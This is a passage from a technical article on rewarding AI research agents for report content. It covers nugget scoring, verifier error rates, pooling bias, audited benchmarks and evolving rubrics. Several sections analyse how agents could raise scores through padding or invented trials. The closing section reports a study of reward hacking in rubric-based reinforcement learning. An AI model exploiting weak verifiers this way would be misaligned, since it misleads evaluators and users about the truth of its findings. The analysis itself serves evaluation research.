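where $R$ is recall of the vital facts. Voorhees set $\beta$ to 5, which gives recall much more weight than precision. The example answer about Reeve contained two of the three vital facts and one other, so its recall was 0.67 and its allowance 300 characters. It was only about 170 characters long, which makes its precision 1 and its score about 0.68. The answer also included the words "the name attraction", which tell the reader nothing, but they cost it nothing either.

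This rule penalizes additions less than ordinary F1 does. Suppose each claim in reports A and B takes 150 characters and all 20 reference points are vital. A's precision is then 1,200/2,250, or 0.53, and B's is 1,200/3,000, or 0.40. Their scores are 0.597 and 0.589, so the five additions lower B's score by 0.008, compared with 0.086 under F1. If the assessors listed the additions as non-vital facts, B's allowance would grow to 1,700 characters and its score to 0.599. TREC assessors could do this because they drew up the list after seeing all the systems' answers.

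Non-vital facts still received no direct credit. *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) found that this made the scores unstable. One question about the F-16 fighter plane had a single vital fact, that the first F-16s were built in 1974, and any answer without it scored zero. In the 2004 test, the median score was zero on 41 of 64 questions.

One proposal is to ask several people whether each fact is vital. A fact's weight is the number who say yes, divided by the highest number of yes answers for any fact on that question. With enough assessors, the number of questions with a median score of zero fell from 41 to 23. Adding a second assessor also made the ranking of systems agree significantly better with individual assessors' judgments, but adding more brought no further significant gain.

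An evaluator could set the credit for an addition in the same way. If three of four assessors considered the dizziness figures vital and none considered the recruitment dates vital, the figures would get a weight of 0.75 and the dates 0. Two assessors may not be enough for this, because errors about single facts partly cancel out when ranking systems but not when crediting one addition. The basic method is still in use, and *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) applies it to systems that search for documents before answering.

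### Caps and diminishing credit

Another way to discourage padding is to limit how many supported facts can earn credit. The developers of the verifier SAFE proposed a measure called F1@K. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, they considered it impossible in most cases to list every claim that an ideal answer should contain. They therefore replaced the list with a number $K$, the number of supported facts beyond which the reader no longer cares about finding more. With $S$ supported claims out of $C$,

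$$P=\frac{S}{C},\qquad R_K=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

If $S$ is 0, the score is 0. Suppose $K=20$ and sources support 12 of A's 15 claims and 17 of B's 20. A has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.60 and an F1@K of 0.686. B has 0.85 for all three. The additions now earn credit even though the reference doesn't contain them, but five facts about the manufacturer's history would have earned just as much.

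Despite the cap, padding can raise an answer's score after it reaches $K$ supported facts. An answer with 20 supported claims out of 23 scores 0.930. Adding 20 true but trivial claims can't raise the answer's recall, but does raise its precision to 40/43 and its score to 0.964, because the three errors become a smaller share of its claims.

The choice of $K$ also affects how much an addition is worth. B leads A by 0.16 with $K=20$ but by only 0.03 with $K=10$, because both reports have full recall at $K=10$. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets $K$ to the median number of facts in all the tested models' answers, so it depends on which models are in the test. Amatya and colleagues found that changing these models could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same answers. Chen and colleagues avoid $K$ and credit detail through the logarithm in their reward, which increases by 0.33 when supported claims go from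 12 to 17 but by only 0.09 when they go from 50 to 55.

*TruthInsightBench* mainly rewards quality. It multiplies the quality score of the best discovery in a report by 0.60 and that of the second best by 0.20. It then adds a bonus of 4 points for the first discovery that scores at least 40 out of 100, 2 points for each of the next three, and nothing after that. An agent therefore gains little by listing many minor discoveries.

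However, the minimum of 40 is fairly easy to reach. The average discovery earned about 35 points for traceable evidence and more than 8 for novelty, so it could qualify even if the agent never tested a competing explanation or checked whether the result held up under a different analysis.

### When an addition pays

The evaluator also has to decide what happens when the verifier rejects an addition. Suppose the verifier accepts a true claim with probability $t$ and a false one with probability $f$. An accepted addition earns $b$ and a rejected one costs $c$. On average, the two kinds of claim are worth

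$$\text{true: }tb-(1-t)c\qquad\qquad\text{false: }fb-(1-f)c$$

In their comparison of verifiers on research reports, Huang and colleagues give $t$ (as recall) and precision $p$, but not $f$. If a share $\pi$ of the claims is supported, $f$ follows from

$$f=\frac{\pi\,t\,(1-p)}{(1-\pi)\,p}$$

Most of their accuracy figures imply that $\pi$ is about 0.62. The values of $f$ and the payoffs in the next table are calculated from their figures, assuming $b=c=1$, and are not results they report.

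| Verifier | t | f | Payoff for a true addition | Payoff for a false addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 0.37 | 0.24 | −0.26 | −0.53 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 0.88 | 0.24 | +0.76 | −0.52 |
| GPT-Researcher | 0.99 | 0.81 | +0.98 | +0.61 |

With VeriScore, an agent that reports a true finding loses on average, so it would do better to add nothing. With GPT-Researcher, even an invented trial earns more than half as much as a real one. Only DeepFact-Eval rewards true additions and penalizes false ones at these prices. (The description of the test set implies a $\pi$ closer to 0.59, which would lower $f$ for GPT-Researcher to about 0.71. False additions would then earn about 0.42, and none of the signs in the table would change.)

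An agent usually can't be certain that a claim is true. If the probability is $q$, the verifier accepts the claim with probability $qt+(1-q)f$. Adding it pays when this is greater than $c/(b+c)$, or

$$q>\frac{\dfrac{c}{b+c}-f}{t-f}$$

For DeepFact-Eval with $b=c=1$, the threshold is (0.50 − 0.24)/(0.88 − 0.24), or about 40%. An agent would gain on average by including a claim that is more likely to be false than true, as long as its chance of being true was above 40%. Raising the penalty makes the agent's best policy more cautious. The next table gives the threshold for different values of $c$, with $b$ still equal to 1:

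| Penalty c | DeepFact-Eval | VeriScore | GPT-Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | always pays | always pays | always pays |
| 0.4 | 7% | 37% | always pays |
| 0.5 | 15% | 73% | always pays |
| 1 | 40% | never pays | always pays |
| 2 | 66% | never pays | always pays |
| 5 | 92% | never pays | 15% |
| 10 | never pays | never pays | 56% |

An evaluator who wants agents to add only claims that are at least two-thirds likely to be true could use DeepFact-Eval with a penalty of 2. A penalty of 10 would be too high, because DeepFact-Eval rejects about 12% of true claims, so adding a true claim would lower an agent's score on average.

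In principle, the evaluator can also find a workable penalty for the other two verifiers. With VeriScore, the penalty has to be between about 0.31 and 0.59, and small adjustments within that range change the threshold a lot. With GPT-Researcher, the penalty has to be above 4, and the threshold is very sensitive to the estimate of $f$. At a penalty of 5, the threshold rises from 15% to about 45% if $f$ is 0.71 instead of 0.81.

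The penalty can't compensate fully for a weak verifier. The difference between the payoffs for a true and a false addition is $(t-f)(b+c)$. With $b=c=1$, that is 1.28 for DeepFact-Eval, 0.37 for GPT-Researcher and 0.27 for VeriScore. Raising $b$ and $c$ would increase the difference, but it would also make each wrong verdict more harmful.

These error rates apply to claims in research reports and could differ elsewhere. In the human audit by Amatya and colleagues, which used biographies and general questions, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. A rejection was therefore much weaker evidence than an acceptance, which is a reason to make the penalty smaller than the reward.

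The evaluator could also penalize only claims that the evidence contradicts, and give zero when the verifier finds no evidence either way. This would avoid penalizing true findings that are hard to confirm. But an invented trial would be penalized only if a source contradicted it, and it would be rewarded whenever the verifier accepted it by mistake.

*TruthInsightBench* can limit its penalty to contradicted claims because its judge has the agent's analysis and results. It deducts 5 points for each claim whose direction they clearly contradict. An agent's third discovery adds only 2 points, so if the judge caught every error, the agent should include it only if it was at least 5/7, or 71%, likely to be right. However, the total deduction is capped at 10 points, so errors after the second carry no further penalty.

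### A combined reward

A reward for research reports could combine these ideas as follows:

$$r=\frac{M+b\min(V,V_{\max})-cX}{N}$$

Here $M/N$ is recall, as before. $V$ is the total weight of the additions that the verifier accepts, after the evaluator removes duplicates. Each addition is weighted from 0 to 1 by its relevance and importance. $X$ is the number of additions that the verifier rejects, and $V_{\max}$ limits the total weight that can earn credit.

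With $N=20$, reasonable starting values might be $b=c=0.5$ and $V_{\max}=10$. An important addition is then worth half a reference point, because an expert chose the reference points but not the addition. Additions can raise the reward by at most 0.25 in total. Once a report reaches that limit, another addition can only lower its score, so the agent has a reason to stop adding more.

A true but irrelevant claim has a weight of 0, so it does not affect the score, like a non-vital fact at TREC. If reports became too long, the evaluator could add a length penalty. Checking relevance first would save money on verification, but false, irrelevant claims would then go unpenalized.

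Suppose that A's three unmatched claims are false, that B adds five true findings with a weight of 1, and that a third report replaces those findings with five plausible inventions. The average rewards would be:

| Verifier | Report A | Report B, five true additions | Five invented additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.525 | 0.650 | 0.400 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 0.561 | 0.657 | 0.496 |
| VeriScore | 0.560 | 0.528 | 0.494 |
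| GPT-Researcher | 0.646 | 0.768 | 0.722 |

With DeepFact-Eval, the rewards rank the reports correctly. With VeriScore, B falls below A, and with GPT-Researcher, the report with five invented trials scores higher than the one that omits them. Lowering $c$ to 0.2 would correct the order for VeriScore, giving rewards of 0.595, 0.610 and 0.586. But each verdict would then change the reward by 0.035, more than twice the gap between A and B, so one wrong verdict could reverse their order.

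The formula also still penalizes corrections. Report C, which replaces an outdated figure from the reference with the current one, loses a whole reference point and gains at most half of one for the addition. Even with a perfect verifier, it scores 0.025 less than A. With DeepFact-Eval and $c=0.5$, $b$ would have to be about 1.2 for the correction to break even. Every addition would then be worth more than a reference point, and an agent could raise its score by looking for additions instead of covering the reference points.

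## Revising the reference when a report finds something new

An evaluator can avoid penalizing report C by correcting the reference instead of adjusting the reward. Once the reference gives the migraine trial's current figure, C matches 12 of the 20 points (recall 0.60) and A, which still has the old figure, matches 11 (recall 0.55), reversing their earlier scores. The evaluator can also add new findings to the reference, as with B's five in the earlier example of an expanded reference, so that every later report containing them gets credit.

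A mistake in the reference also affects every later report, so the evaluator needs a good way to decide what goes in.

### How search-engine tests handle unexpected results

The organizers of TREC have dealt with a similar problem since 1992. They test search engines on collections that can hold a million documents, too many for assessors to read for every topic. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes how TREC builds its answer keys by pooling. The organizers take the top documents from each participating system's results, typically the first 100, and combine them into a pool. Assessors judge every document in the pool for relevance, and everything outside it counts as irrelevant.

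A relevant document can therefore enter the answer key even if no assessor knew about it, as long as one system ranked it highly. But a system evaluated after the assessors have finished is in the same position as report B, because it gets no credit for finding a relevant document that nobody judged.

Researchers estimate the size of this bias by removing from the answer key the relevant documents that only one system's developers contributed, then scoring that system again as if it had arrived after the key was made. On four older English-language collections, scores fell by an average of 0.5% to 2.2%, about as much as they change when different assessors judge the documents. On a collection from 2005, however, one system's score fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202.

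That system built its queries in an unusual way, from words that were common in relevant documents from an earlier collection. Many other systems favored documents that contained the words in the topic's title, and those documents filled much of the pool. The unusual system contributed about 405 relevant documents that no other system did, although its overall score was close to the median. So a small average bias can hide a large penalty for a system that searches differently, which is the kind of system most likely to make additions.

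The test can also miss a bias that affects every system in the pool. If the systems all search in similar ways, removing one changes little, because the others found the same documents. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) argues that such tests use only the systems available when the organizers built the collection and may not detect "unknown unknowns". Yilmaz and Mitra (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, simulated pools from older systems, which mostly match words. They found that these pools can bias the scores of neural systems, which may retrieve different types of relevant documents.

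Webber and Park (2009), in *Score adjustment for correction of pooling bias*, propose estimating how much a new system's score is reduced and adjusting the score to compensate. They note that an estimate based on removing existing systems assumes that the new system resembles them. This assumption is least likely to hold for a system that searches differently.

A more direct correction is to judge whatever the new system found. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) did this in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, using GPT-4.1 to assess documents from 11 search systems and four collections. When they treated the documents found by only one family of systems as irrelevant, scores fell by up to 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 19 pairs of systems changed order. Judging those documents removed all 19 errors, which was almost inevitable because leaving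 out those judgments had caused the errors. The more useful result is that pooling avoided about two-thirds of the judgments that separate evaluations would have required, because the systems often found the same documents.

An evaluator could treat research reports the same way, by judging each new agent's unmatched claims once and reusing the verdicts. But a TREC assessor only has to decide whether a document is relevant, while the evaluator would also have to check whether each claim is true.

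### Auditing disagreements before scoring

Huang and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding such cases, called Audit-then-Score. They use it to maintain their benchmark for comparing fact-checkers. Each entry contains a claim, the report it came from, a verdict and a written rationale for it.

The agent under test, or challenger, checks every claim. When its verdict differs from the benchmark's, it submits its own verdict with a rationale and evidence. An auditor, either a human expert or another agent, compares the two rationales and accepts the challenger's only if it is stronger. The evaluator then updates the benchmark and scores the challenger against the new version.

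A reference report could work the same way. B's agent would submit the third migraine trial with a link to the paper. An auditor would read the paper, decide whether the dizziness figures were important enough to include, and if so add them to the reference before anyone scored B. Huang and colleagues didn't test that decision, because their list of claims was fixed and only the verdicts and rationales could change.

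The researchers did test how well experts judge claims without help. They recruited PhD students who had published in their fields to check reports on questions from their own specialties. The researchers already knew the correct verdicts for 143 of the claims. Of these, 120 were sentences from real reports into which they had inserted an error, and the other 23 were narrow claims they had confirmed against the cited source. The students knew that some claims were tests they had to pass to get full pay, but not which ones.

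Working alone, the experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They then audited three increasingly strong agents, one per round:

| Round | What the experts did | Claims that needed expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Judged the claims alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | Audited SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
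| 2 | Audited DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | Audited DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

Building the whole benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work, but the three audit rounds took up only about a third of the time spent on these claims. Each round left fewer disagreements, so the next one took less work.

The experts' low starting score came mostly from accepting planted errors, so it doesn't show that they are little better than chance at recognizing true claims. Of the hidden claims, 120 were planted errors and only 23 were true, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The experts got 56 wrong, so they must have accepted at least 33 planted errors, even if they rejected every true claim. The study is therefore good evidence that experts overlook errors in long reports and that audits help them catch these errors. It is much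 weaker evidence of how often an auditor would accept a true addition, because so few of the claims were true. The experts also looked at some claims several times, which could account for part of the improvement.

The results for the first audit round show how the experts responded to the agent's evidence:

| Expert at first | Agent | Expert after the audit | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
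| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

On 23 claims, the expert had been right and the agent wrong. The agent misled the expert on 4 of them, or about one in six. Those 4 were only 2.8% of all the claims. The experts were also too cautious at times, keeping their wrong verdict in 8 of the 40 cases where the agent correctly challenged it. If auditors treated corrections to a reference report similarly, they would reject about one valid correction in five.

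Huang and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which a verdict changed only if both the human auditor and an agent auditor agreed. Accuracy rose by about two percentage points in the second audit round but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third. That drop is a single claim out of 143, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either rule. Auditing fewer disagreements had a larger effect. Final accuracy was 89.5% when three-quarters of them were audited in each round, but 76.2% when only a quarter were.

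To see whether agents could replace the human auditors, Huang and colleagues had three agents check the claims alone and then audit one another. In every pairing, the auditor's final verdicts were more accurate than the audited agent's. A weaker agent auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. The researchers infer that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does. An agent auditor could therefore be good enough to compare two rationales about the migraine trial, but some other agent would first have to find the trial.

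They plan to use mostly agent auditors and to start an audit only when a challenger does better than the current benchmark on the hidden claims. This saves money but could exclude useful evidence, because an agent that is usually less accurate than the benchmark may still be the only one to find the third trial.

### Rubrics that change during training

Human audits are too slow for training, where a policy may produce hundreds of reports at every step. Shao and colleagues have a language model revise the criteria instead. They call this method reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics and used it to train DR Tulu, a research agent.

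Before training, a program runs searches for each question, and a language model turns the results into an initial rubric, whose criteria are used throughout training. At each step, the policy produces eight rollouts for a question. GPT-4.1 compares them using the reports, the search results behind them and the existing criteria. It then writes one to five new criteria, or none if the existing ones are sufficient. Positive criteria describe strengths or relevant new knowledge that the rubric lacks, and negative criteria describe faults such as copying long passages from sources.

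A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores all eight reports on the old and new criteria, and the training program updates the policy. The program then calculates the standard deviation of the scores on each criterion it has added during training. It deletes the criteria on which every report got the same score, since they don't distinguish between the reports, and keeps up to five of the rest, choosing those with the largest standard deviations.

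Suppose the initial search finds the two migraine trials that the reference covers, and the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Each of the eight rollouts meets six of them, so every report has a reward of 0.60 and an advantage of 0. But one rollout has also found the third trial. GPT-4.1 detects this and adds a criterion that the report should mention dizziness in 9% of patients at the higher dose. The report with the third trial now gets 7/11, or 0.64, and the others get 6/11, or 0.55.

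If nothing else affects the reward, the advantages are +2.65 for the report with the new trial and −0.38 for each of the others. Training immediately makes that report's rollout more likely, so the new trial earns credit even though the initial rubric didn't contain it.

The new criterion may not last, though. For a yes-or-no criterion that a share $p$ of the rollouts meet, the spread is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

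With eight rollouts, this gives:

| Reports that meet the criterion | Spread |
|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.50 |

The spread is largest when half the reports meet the criterion. If five other added criteria each split the reports more evenly, the program drops the one about dizziness. The rule treats a discovery that only one report made the same way as a routine point that only one report missed.

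Even if the criterion survives, the program may delete it the next time the policy works on the question. If each rollout still has a one-in-eight chance of finding the trial, the chance that none of the eight finds it is $(7/8)^8$, or 34%. All eight reports would then score 0 on the criterion, and the program would remove it because the scores don't vary. GPT-4.1 can write the criterion again if a later rollout finds the trial, but the rubric doesn't accumulate discoveries as a TREC pool does.

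Corrections are harder for this method than new facts. If the initial search found the old figure for one of the trials, a criterion requiring that figure could stay in the rubric until training ended. A new criterion could reward the current figure, but a report that gave only the current figure would still lose credit under the old criterion.

To test the evolving criteria, Shao and colleagues trained a model on the initial search-based criteria alone. Its average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during training. They attribute the widening to new knowledge that the evolving criteria capture as the policy explores.

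This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate credit for new findings. It also removed the negative criteria, which can improve reports by discouraging faults. In a small test with one question, some reports contained irrelevant Python code, and negative criteria made this less common. Removing evolving criteria also leaves fewer ways to tell the eight reports apart, whether or not they differ in new facts. The benchmarks score reports on the benchmarks' own criteria, which don't measure how many true findings an agent added. A better test would remove only the criteria about new facts, then count the verified additions in the reports.

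### Whether new criteria are true

The training procedure has no separate step for checking a new criterion before using it. GPT-4.1 can compare a report with the search results behind it, and Shao and colleagues expect this to support fact-checking. But its instructions are to produce criteria that separate good reports from bad ones and that the rubric doesn't already cover. They don't include verifying facts. A criterion based on an invented trial in one report could meet both conditions.

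The smaller model that scores the reports can't catch the mistake by reading sources, because it gets only the question, the report and the criterion. A separate citation reward offers some protection by checking whether the cited passages support the report's claims. But the researchers turned it off after step 650 to speed up training and turned it back on at step 3,350, after the agent's citations got worse. It was off for about two-thirds of the 4,000 steps.

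They also checked the accuracy of some criteria in a separate analysis, using a model with web search. About half of the evolving criteria stated a specific fact, and these had an accuracy score of 1.00. The score was 0.97 for criteria from the initial search and 0.94 for criteria that a model wrote from memory. This suggests that looking at search results helps the model write accurate criteria. But they told the checker not to lower the score for claims it couldn't verify, so a score of 1.00 means that it found no errors, and a criterion about an obscure invented trial might have passed.

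An evaluator could add the missing step fairly cheaply. With eight rollouts and at most five new criteria, a verifier would check at most five claims per question, compared with 240 in the earlier example, where every addition was checked. At $1.16 per claim, the full version of DeepFact-Eval would cost no more than $5.80 per question. The evaluator could also keep verified criteria in a permanent list, so that a small spread wouldn't remove them.

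### Other ways to change the criteria

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a criterion only when every report in the group fully meets it. A criterion that no report meets stays, because it may describe something the policy still has to learn. Under this rule, the criterion about dizziness would stay until all eight reports fully met it.

But a new criterion can be added to the rubric only when an old one is removed. If the eight migraine reports all failed different parts of the rubric, no criterion could be replaced, and reporting the third trial would earn nothing. The model that writes the criteria is also instructed to assess observable qualities without prescribing a particular response, which doesn't fit a requirement to report one specific trial.

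Tian and colleagues tested their method on video scripts, where it raised the average score from 71.98 with fixed criteria for each request to 75.80. Their adaptation of DR Tulu's method scored 70.37, lower than the fixed criteria. This suggests that revising criteria doesn't always help and that the rule for replacing them matters. The result doesn't show which rule is better for research reports, because the scripts didn't depend on finding facts. The best version of *RARE* wrote criteria about flaws and gained 3.82 points, while a version that wrote criteria about strengths gained 1.98. If the same were true of research reports, evolving rubrics might help more by discouraging faults than by rewarding discoveries.

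In *Self-Evolving Deep Research*, Zhu and colleagues train one model both to write reports and to evaluate them. As the evaluator, it chooses which qualities to score and how much weight to give each. It can also search for evidence and check citations. Its reward for a report is

$$R=a\left(1+\sum_j w_j s_j\right)$$

where $a$ is a score for the report's validity or accuracy, $s_j$ is the score for quality $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. If $a$ is 0, the report earns nothing, however well it does on the other qualities. DR Tulu's rubric score has no such factor, so this formula could do more to discourage an invented trial, provided that the evaluator recognizes it.

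However, the evaluator's own reward could work against discoveries because it depends on how often the conclusions of different reports agree. Eight reports form 28 pairs. If seven conclude that the migraine drug is safe for drivers and one disagrees because of the third trial, only 21 pairs agree, and the evaluator's reward falls from 1 to 0.75. The evaluator could raise its reward by choosing qualities that lead all eight reports to the same conclusion, even if that conclusion doesn't account for the trial.

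Zhu and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of stability, not as proof of correctness. When they trained only the evaluator and kept the report writer fixed, the evaluator learned to choose superficial criteria that produced consistent reports, and citation quality fell sharply. Training both together avoided this and improved scores on research benchmarks. The method was still sensitive to the number of rollouts per question. Training collapsed with ten rollouts and produced no meaningful improvement with three.

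### Comparing scores from different versions

Revising a reference changes what a score means. Report A's recall fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when the reference expanded, which could make the agent look worse even though the report had not changed.

The evaluator should therefore report each score with the version of the reference used, and rescore old reports when comparing them with new ones, because an old report may contain a finding that wasn't in the reference at the time. Huang and colleagues keep dated copies of their benchmark, list the changes and link each result to one version. If one of A's three unmatched claims turned out to be true and the evaluator later added it to the reference, dividing A's old 12 matches by the new, larger number of reference points would give A too little credit.

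Adding points to a reference can also change which agent ranks first, even if neither agent found any of them. Consider two agents, X and Y, and two questions with 20 reference points each. The evaluator adds five points to the first question after a third agent discovers them:

| | First question | Second question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X, original reference | 16/20 = 0.80 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 0.600 |
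| Agent Y, original reference | 10/20 = 0.50 | 13/20 = 0.65 | 0.575 |
| Agent X, expanded reference | 16/25 = 0.64 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 0.520 |
| Agent Y, expanded reference | 10/25 = 0.40 | 13/20 = 0.65 | 0.525 |

X still leads on the first question, but Y now has the higher average because the additions give that question less weight.

Such reversals may be uncommon in practice. Nelson and colleagues tried 500 random orders of adding systems to the pool on each of their four collections, and the only pairs of systems that changed places had final scores within 0.001 of each other. But their collections had between 50 and 648 queries. A research benchmark with fewer questions, or with most of its additions on a few questions, could be less stable.

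Changing criteria is less of a problem within a training step, because GRPO compares reports graded with the same rubric. But it makes rewards from different steps hard to compare. If the average reward falls from 0.60 to 0.55, the policy may have become worse or the criteria harder. To find out which, developers need a separate test with fixed questions and criteria, and a count of verified additions.

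An agent that contributes to the reference may have an advantage over later agents. To measure this advantage, the evaluator could use the TREC test and temporarily remove the points that came only from that agent's reports. B's recall would fall from 0.68 back to 0.60. Some of this difference is deserved, because B found more.

### Errors that nobody disputes

Adding a false finding to the reference does more harm than crediting it in a single reward. If the evaluator adds an invented trial to the 20 reference points, a report that covers all the true points scores 20/21, or 0.95, and one that also repeats the invention scores 1.00. In training, the policy would be rewarded for repeating the invented trial as long as the criterion remained.

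Audits can remove such errors only when someone disputes them. In the first audit round, the expert and the agent were both wrong on 16 of the 143 hidden claims, and the expert corrected none of them. Later rounds with stronger agents reduced the total number of errors to 13. But an agent that searches the same pages and reads them the same way as earlier agents may repeat their mistake, and the reference will then look more reliable because everyone agrees with it.

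Adding more auditors doesn't necessarily help. In an early trial, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first. This increased agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

The risk is greater when one model both writes the criteria and learns from them. In one version of *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, the model searches for evidence, writes a rubric from it, trains on that rubric and writes the next one. If it misread a trial's placebo figure as the drug's, it could write the mistake into the rubric and earn a reward for repeating it. Of the models that trained on their own rubrics, the one with three rounds had the best overall results, so such errors didn't prevent the method from working. But average benchmark scores can improve even if individual rubrics contain many wrong facts.

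To limit this danger, Huang and colleagues plan to bring experts back whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the benchmark's verdicts, and to keep testing against hidden claims with known answers. A reference for research reports would need similar checks. The test claims would need to include some that the evaluator knows are true but most agents miss, because a test made up mostly of planted errors could favor auditors who reject nearly everything new.

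## What a trained model learns about looking for something new

Training on a score that ignores report B's additions affects how the policy later searches and writes. Suppose the policy produces four rollouts on the migraine question, and two end in reports like A. The other two include an extra search of a trial registry and end in reports like B, with five more true findings.

### How a tiny difference becomes a strong signal

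If the reward is recall, all four rollouts get 0.60 and every advantage is 0, so training on this question neither encourages nor discourages the extra search.

If the reward is F1, the two A rollouts get 0.686 and the two B rollouts get 0.600. The mean is 0.643 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so

$$a_A=\frac{0.686-0.643}{0.043}=+1,\qquad a_B=\frac{0.600-0.643}{0.043}=-1$$

Training makes rollouts like B less likely, and the registry search along with them. The size of the reward gap doesn't matter, because GRPO divides it by the spread in rewards, which grows in proportion to the gap. When two rollouts share one reward and two share another, the advantages are always +1 and −1.

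A penalty too small to notice in the scores can therefore have the same effect. Suppose a developer uses recall but subtracts 0.001 for each claim to discourage long reports. A gets 0.585, B gets 0.580, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. A small penalty for each search would do the same.

Some developers do penalize excessive searching. *VideoSearcher* (2026), which covers "video deep research", penalizes excessive and duplicate searches. *O-Researcher* (2026) gives tool use a weight of 0.2 in the reward and scores it on the number of searches or the number of page reads, whichever is smaller. The score rises from 0 at two calls to 1 at eight, then drops to −1 at nine. If finding the third trial raised that count from eight to nine, the agent would lose 0.4 before the final rescaling, while the quality of the whole report has a weight of only 0.6. Other developers reward search instead.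 In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu and colleagues give it a tenth of the reward, which could keep the agent searching the registry but wouldn't reward it for reporting what it found.

In practice, rollouts also differ in other ways, which weakens the effect. Suppose that one report of each kind covers 10 reference points and the other covers 14, while the A reports still make 15 claims and the B reports 20. The next table gives the average advantage of each kind.

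| Reward | A, equal coverage | B, equal coverage | A, unequal coverage | B, unequal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 | +1 | −1 | +0.37 | −0.37 |
| Recall minus 0.001 per claim | +1 | −1 | +0.025 | −0.025 |
| Recall plus 0.025 per verified addition | −1 | +1 | −0.53 | +0.53 |

When reports cover different numbers of points, a B report that covers 14 has a positive advantage even under F1, so training reinforces its whole rollout, including the registry search. The B report that covers 10 points has a larger negative advantage.

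More generally, let $\delta$ be the amount by which the additions change the reward, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation that everything else produces. If the two kinds of report are equally common and otherwise vary in the same way, the gap between their average advantages is

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta^2/4}}$$

The length penalty in the example makes $\delta$ equal to 0.005. The gap is 2 when nothing else differs but only 0.05 when $\sigma$ is 0.10. Even a gap of 0.05 could matter over thousands of questions, because the length penalty always favors A, while differences in coverage can favor either kind of report.

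The last row of the table shows that rewarding verified additions reverses the incentive if the verifier makes no mistakes. With VeriScore as the verifier, however, the combined reward from the break-even discussion averaged 0.560 for A and 0.528 for B. If the four rollouts got exactly those rewards, dividing by the spread would give A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, so a slight error in the verifier's average would become a full-strength signal in the wrong direction.

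*Thomson* (2026) describes training rewards that could credit some additions. Experts write a rubric for each question, but judges also assess every claim for relevance and factuality, and classify every sentence as material, supporting or non-essential. A sentence is material if removing it would change the advice. The dizziness figures could count as material even if no rubric criterion mentions them. But this part of the reward is an average over all sentences, so a true finding that only supports the advice could lower it.

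### What happens to qualities the rubric leaves out

The calculation predicts that training can work against things the reward doesn't count. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better at the task the reward is supposed to measure.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, computed the rewards using a rubric specific to each question. Three stronger models from different companies then graded the answers to check the training judge.

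With the weak judge, many of the gains came from its mistakes. In medicine, the three checking models unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Common mistakes included crediting answers that met only one of two requirements or that were on the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

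The result from the strong judge matters more for additions, because it concerns what the rubrics omitted. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three checking models to compare the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. The checking models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. Removing the rubric switched the majority vote from the trained model to the original on 304 of 432 prompts.

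Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 overall and on five qualities. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

The rubrics' contents may explain why. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, about 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% went to criteria that check whether the content is correct or penalize unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met for criteria on correctness or unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

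This is good evidence that training against an incomplete rubric can damage qualities the rubric barely measures, even when the judge applies it fairly accurately. It isn't evidence that the trained model reports fewer true discoveries, because the tasks were medical and scientific questions, not research with a search engine, and gave the model little opportunity to discover anything. The longer answers may even have contained more true claims that matched no criterion. Someone would have to check the unmatched claims to find out.

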